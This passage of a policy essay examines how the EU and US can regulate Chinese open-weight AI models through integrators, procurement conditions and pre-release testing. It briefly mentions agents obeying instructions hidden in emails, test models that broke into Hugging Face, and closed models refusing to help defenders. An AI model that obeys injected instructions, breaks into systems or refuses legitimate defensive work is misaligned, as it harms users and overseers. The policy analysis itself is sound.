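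It is less clear whether a company such as Alibaba acts outside commercial activity when it gives a model away, because free models bring customers to its paid cloud service. No court has ruled on this. The integrator's position is the same either way, because the integrator is the party the injured person can find.

### A Chinese model in a Portuguese chatbot

A hypothetical company in Porto with 40 employees sells a customer-service chatbot to online furniture shops. It downloads an open-weight Chinese model from a hub, trains it further on past customer conversations, and runs it on rented servers in Frankfurt. An official could work through the following steps to determine which rules apply.

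1. Find the provider of the model. The Chinese developer offered it for download in the EU, so it is the provider, unless its licence clearly excludes the EU. In that case the Porto firm has taken on the role and should probably change models.
2. Check how much the firm altered it. Running eight chips for three days costs about $1,150 and takes about 8 × 10^20 operations. That is a fortieth of even the lower fallback threshold, so the firm has not become a provider by altering the model.
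3. Look at the product. The Porto firm is the provider of the chatbot. Since August 2026 it has had to design it so that customers know they are dealing with AI.
4. Ask what else the chatbot does. Answering questions about sofas isn't a high-risk use. If a client used it to decide who gets credit, the high-risk duties would apply from December 2027.
5. Follow the data. Customers' messages stay in Frankfurt, so the firm avoids the transfers to China that brought DeepSeek's app into trouble in Berlin. Data protection law still applies to the firm and the shops.
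6. Consider who pays for an injury. If the chatbot tells a parent that a wardrobe doesn't need fixing to the wall, and it falls on a child, the family could claim against the Porto firm. Courts have yet to decide whether a wrong answer makes a chatbot defective.

Only the firm in Porto has duties that regulators could realistically enforce. An official can call the firm, ask for the exact model version and its test results, and order it to fix the chatbot. If the Chinese developer ignores a withdrawal order from the Commission, the Porto firm will still have its copy, because the Commission's powers over general-purpose models are aimed at their providers. National authorities could act against the chatbot if it was itself dangerous.

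Integration rules work well against ordinary risks, such as wrong advice, leaked customer data, or an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email. US government testers measured this last weakness in DeepSeek's models. The rules do little to stop people from using models to make weapons or malware, because those people can download the same weights for free instead of using a company's chatbot.

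### How widely American firms use Chinese models

Buyers are another group that authorities can reach, and American ones have adopted these models quickly. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading open-model repository over the year before the House report, according to Bot Mutiny. The report ranks the best American open-weight model tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but the three companies that the committees examined gave better evidence:

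- Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each.
- Anysphere built the model described above, which it sells under its own name.

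IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures can't show how common the models are. A July 2026 letter from Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. This is probably a misreading of a figure that Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, gave in 2025. His 80% covered only start-ups that used open models, which he put at 20–30% of those he saw. On those numbers, 16–24% of all start-ups would be building on Chinese models.

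The two committee chairmen, both Republicans, don't accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes an earlier letter to DoorDash in which the chairmen accepted that the models can offer good performance, lower costs and more room for customisation.

### What the House chairmen proposed

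The report of 20 November 2026 makes 12 recommendations. They include an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, and regular evaluation of Chinese models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The contract ban would have a narrow waiver process, according to Bot Mutiny.

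The chairmen's main comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. The House intelligence committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen say that models are even harder to replace, because a firm can adapt one, rename it and pass it on inside other products.

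They are right that models are harder to trace, but it is doubtful that models are harder to replace, and their own evidence suggests the opposite. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, but said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Unlike equipment on a mast, a chatbot can be replaced without physical work. Replacement could become harder if firms build more on top of these models, or if American developers offer nothing comparable.

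Their most useful idea for a safety official is the "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. The public learned that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's model only because an independent developer worked it out. Unless sellers have to disclose which model a product uses, buyers can't apply any condition to it, whether about safety or nationality. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require a similar list of software components for connected products from December 2027, though makers won't have to publish it.

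Barring models by country would exclude a Qwen model that Airbnb had tested carefully and admit an American one that nobody had tested. The chairmen have security reasons for caring about origin that are unrelated to test results, such as House Homeland Security Committee evidence that Beijing wants other countries to depend on its models. But an official who wants safe models would do better to ask every supplier for the same tests.

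### Bans on government devices and in contracts

Governments have already used their position as buyers to restrict AI products. Taiwan and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government use in early 2025, and the Czech Republic did the same that July. CDO Magazine reports that several US agencies restrict certain Chinese AI services, while private companies remain free to use them. Congress went further in its defence policy law for 2026, which required the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and barred contractors from using it in defence work.

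Banning an app from government devices protects the government's data, because staff can't type secrets into an app that sends them to China. It doesn't make the underlying model safer, and the developer of a free app loses little when civil servants delete it. A ban in government contracts reaches further, because the American government spends more than $700 billion a year on contracts and its suppliers have suppliers of their own. According to Cotton's letter, large defence contractors use Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool, to build software for the military. If those contractors had to certify that they had used no barred model on their code, Anysphere would have to choose between keeping its base model and keeping some of its best customers, without any law regulating Anysphere.

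No EU rule obliges buyers in general to check the models they buy. Public buyers can write conditions into their contracts, and a group of procurement officials supported by the Commission has published template clauses on AI. A ministry in Lisbon could require the Porto firm to name its base model, show results from a standard test and hand over the file's fingerprint. Such conditions are lawful now and cost little, but each buyer has to decide to include them.

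### The DNA comparison

The United States has tried to use its purchasing power to make DNA suppliers screen their orders, even if they never promised to. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from these companies, and someone could order parts of a dangerous virus. Many suppliers screen voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which promise to screen, have claimed to hold about 80% of the market. That would leave about a fifth of the market, some of it abroad, outside the commitment.

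In 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework that told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that declared they screened orders and customers, rather than regulating the suppliers directly. A supplier in any country would have to comply if it wanted to sell to American universities, even if the US government had no jurisdiction over it.

The condition took effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an order to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. No new version had appeared by early 2026, although the administration's AI Action Plan had endorsed the same idea in July 2025. The condition had been in force for only nine days when the order was signed, so nobody can say whether the approach would have made the remaining suppliers comply.

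The condition had some weaknesses. One president set it through grant rules, so the next could suspend it without asking Congress. It also relied on suppliers to declare that they screened orders. When researchers at MIT sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 shipped them, so such declarations may mean little without test orders. And a buyer spending private money could still go to a supplier that doesn't screen, while the person the policy is meant to stop is unlikely to be spending a federal grant.

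A DNA supplier loses sales when American universities stop buying from it, but when a ministry stops downloading a free AI model, the developer loses only some prestige and perhaps later customers for its paid services. Purchasing conditions should therefore work well on integrators such as Anysphere and on cloud companies that sell open models as a service, but poorly on the laboratories that publish them.

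### Should open models have duties before release?

Defenders of open models give several reasons to regulate them lightly. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside, which they can't do through a chat window. Small companies get a cheap alternative to buying from a few American suppliers. Outsiders can check open models without permission, and the American government could test DeepSeek and Z.ai only because they publish their weights.

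The best example for the argument about resilience is from July 2026, when OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Leading closed models from American companies had refused to process the evidence because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer closes or changes its terms, or if a government cuts off access. That matters to European firms, which buy nearly all their strongest models from abroad.

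The case for duties before release rests on what the models can now do and on the irreversibility of publication. Over several days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Citing public reports, the House Homeland Security Committee writes that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The attack shows that criminals use these models against serious targets, though the attacker might have succeeded without the open model.

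The danger open models add depends on how far they trail closed ones, and the evidence on that gap is mixed. In the government tests described earlier, DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind in April, and Kimi K3 was well behind at browser attacks in July. By September an American developer was reporting that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That developer competes with Z.ai, but NIST also called the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

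A lag of five to eight months between closed and open models gives defenders about that long to repair their software once a closed model can find the flaws. After that, anyone can have the same ability, with no filters and no account to suspend. Requiring developers to delay the strongest open models by a few months would give defenders more time, but only if the requirement bound every developer near the frontier, because a release by any one of them would end the delay.

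Closed developers may be able to control part of the lag. According to Bot Mutiny, three American security agencies concluded in September that six leading Chinese developers had run large campaigns to collect answers from American models and train on them. If the agencies are right, closed developers could lengthen the lag by guarding their services better, which wouldn't require any rule for open models.

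Heavy duties in Europe alone could also backfire. A developer with no European income might exclude the EU from its licence. European integrators would have to find another model, while a criminal in the EU could still download the weights from a hub.

The arguments favor light regulation for most open models, because they are well behind the frontier, many people benefit from them, and the burden of testing each one would outweigh the gains. For the few that come close to the best closed models in hacking or biology, the argument that open release helps research is weaker, because researchers can study a slightly older model almost as well. Developers of these models should test a version without its safeguards and let outsiders do the same before publishing the weights, since no requirement imposed after release can undo a mistake.

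Most of those developers are Chinese, so China's regulator is better placed than any in Brussels or Washington to require such a test. It already assesses public chatbots before launch, though so far it has looked mostly at content. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to the House report. Doing so would slow the flow of new open weights, but the aim would be to gain or keep an advantage rather than to improve safety, and copies already downloaded would be unaffected.
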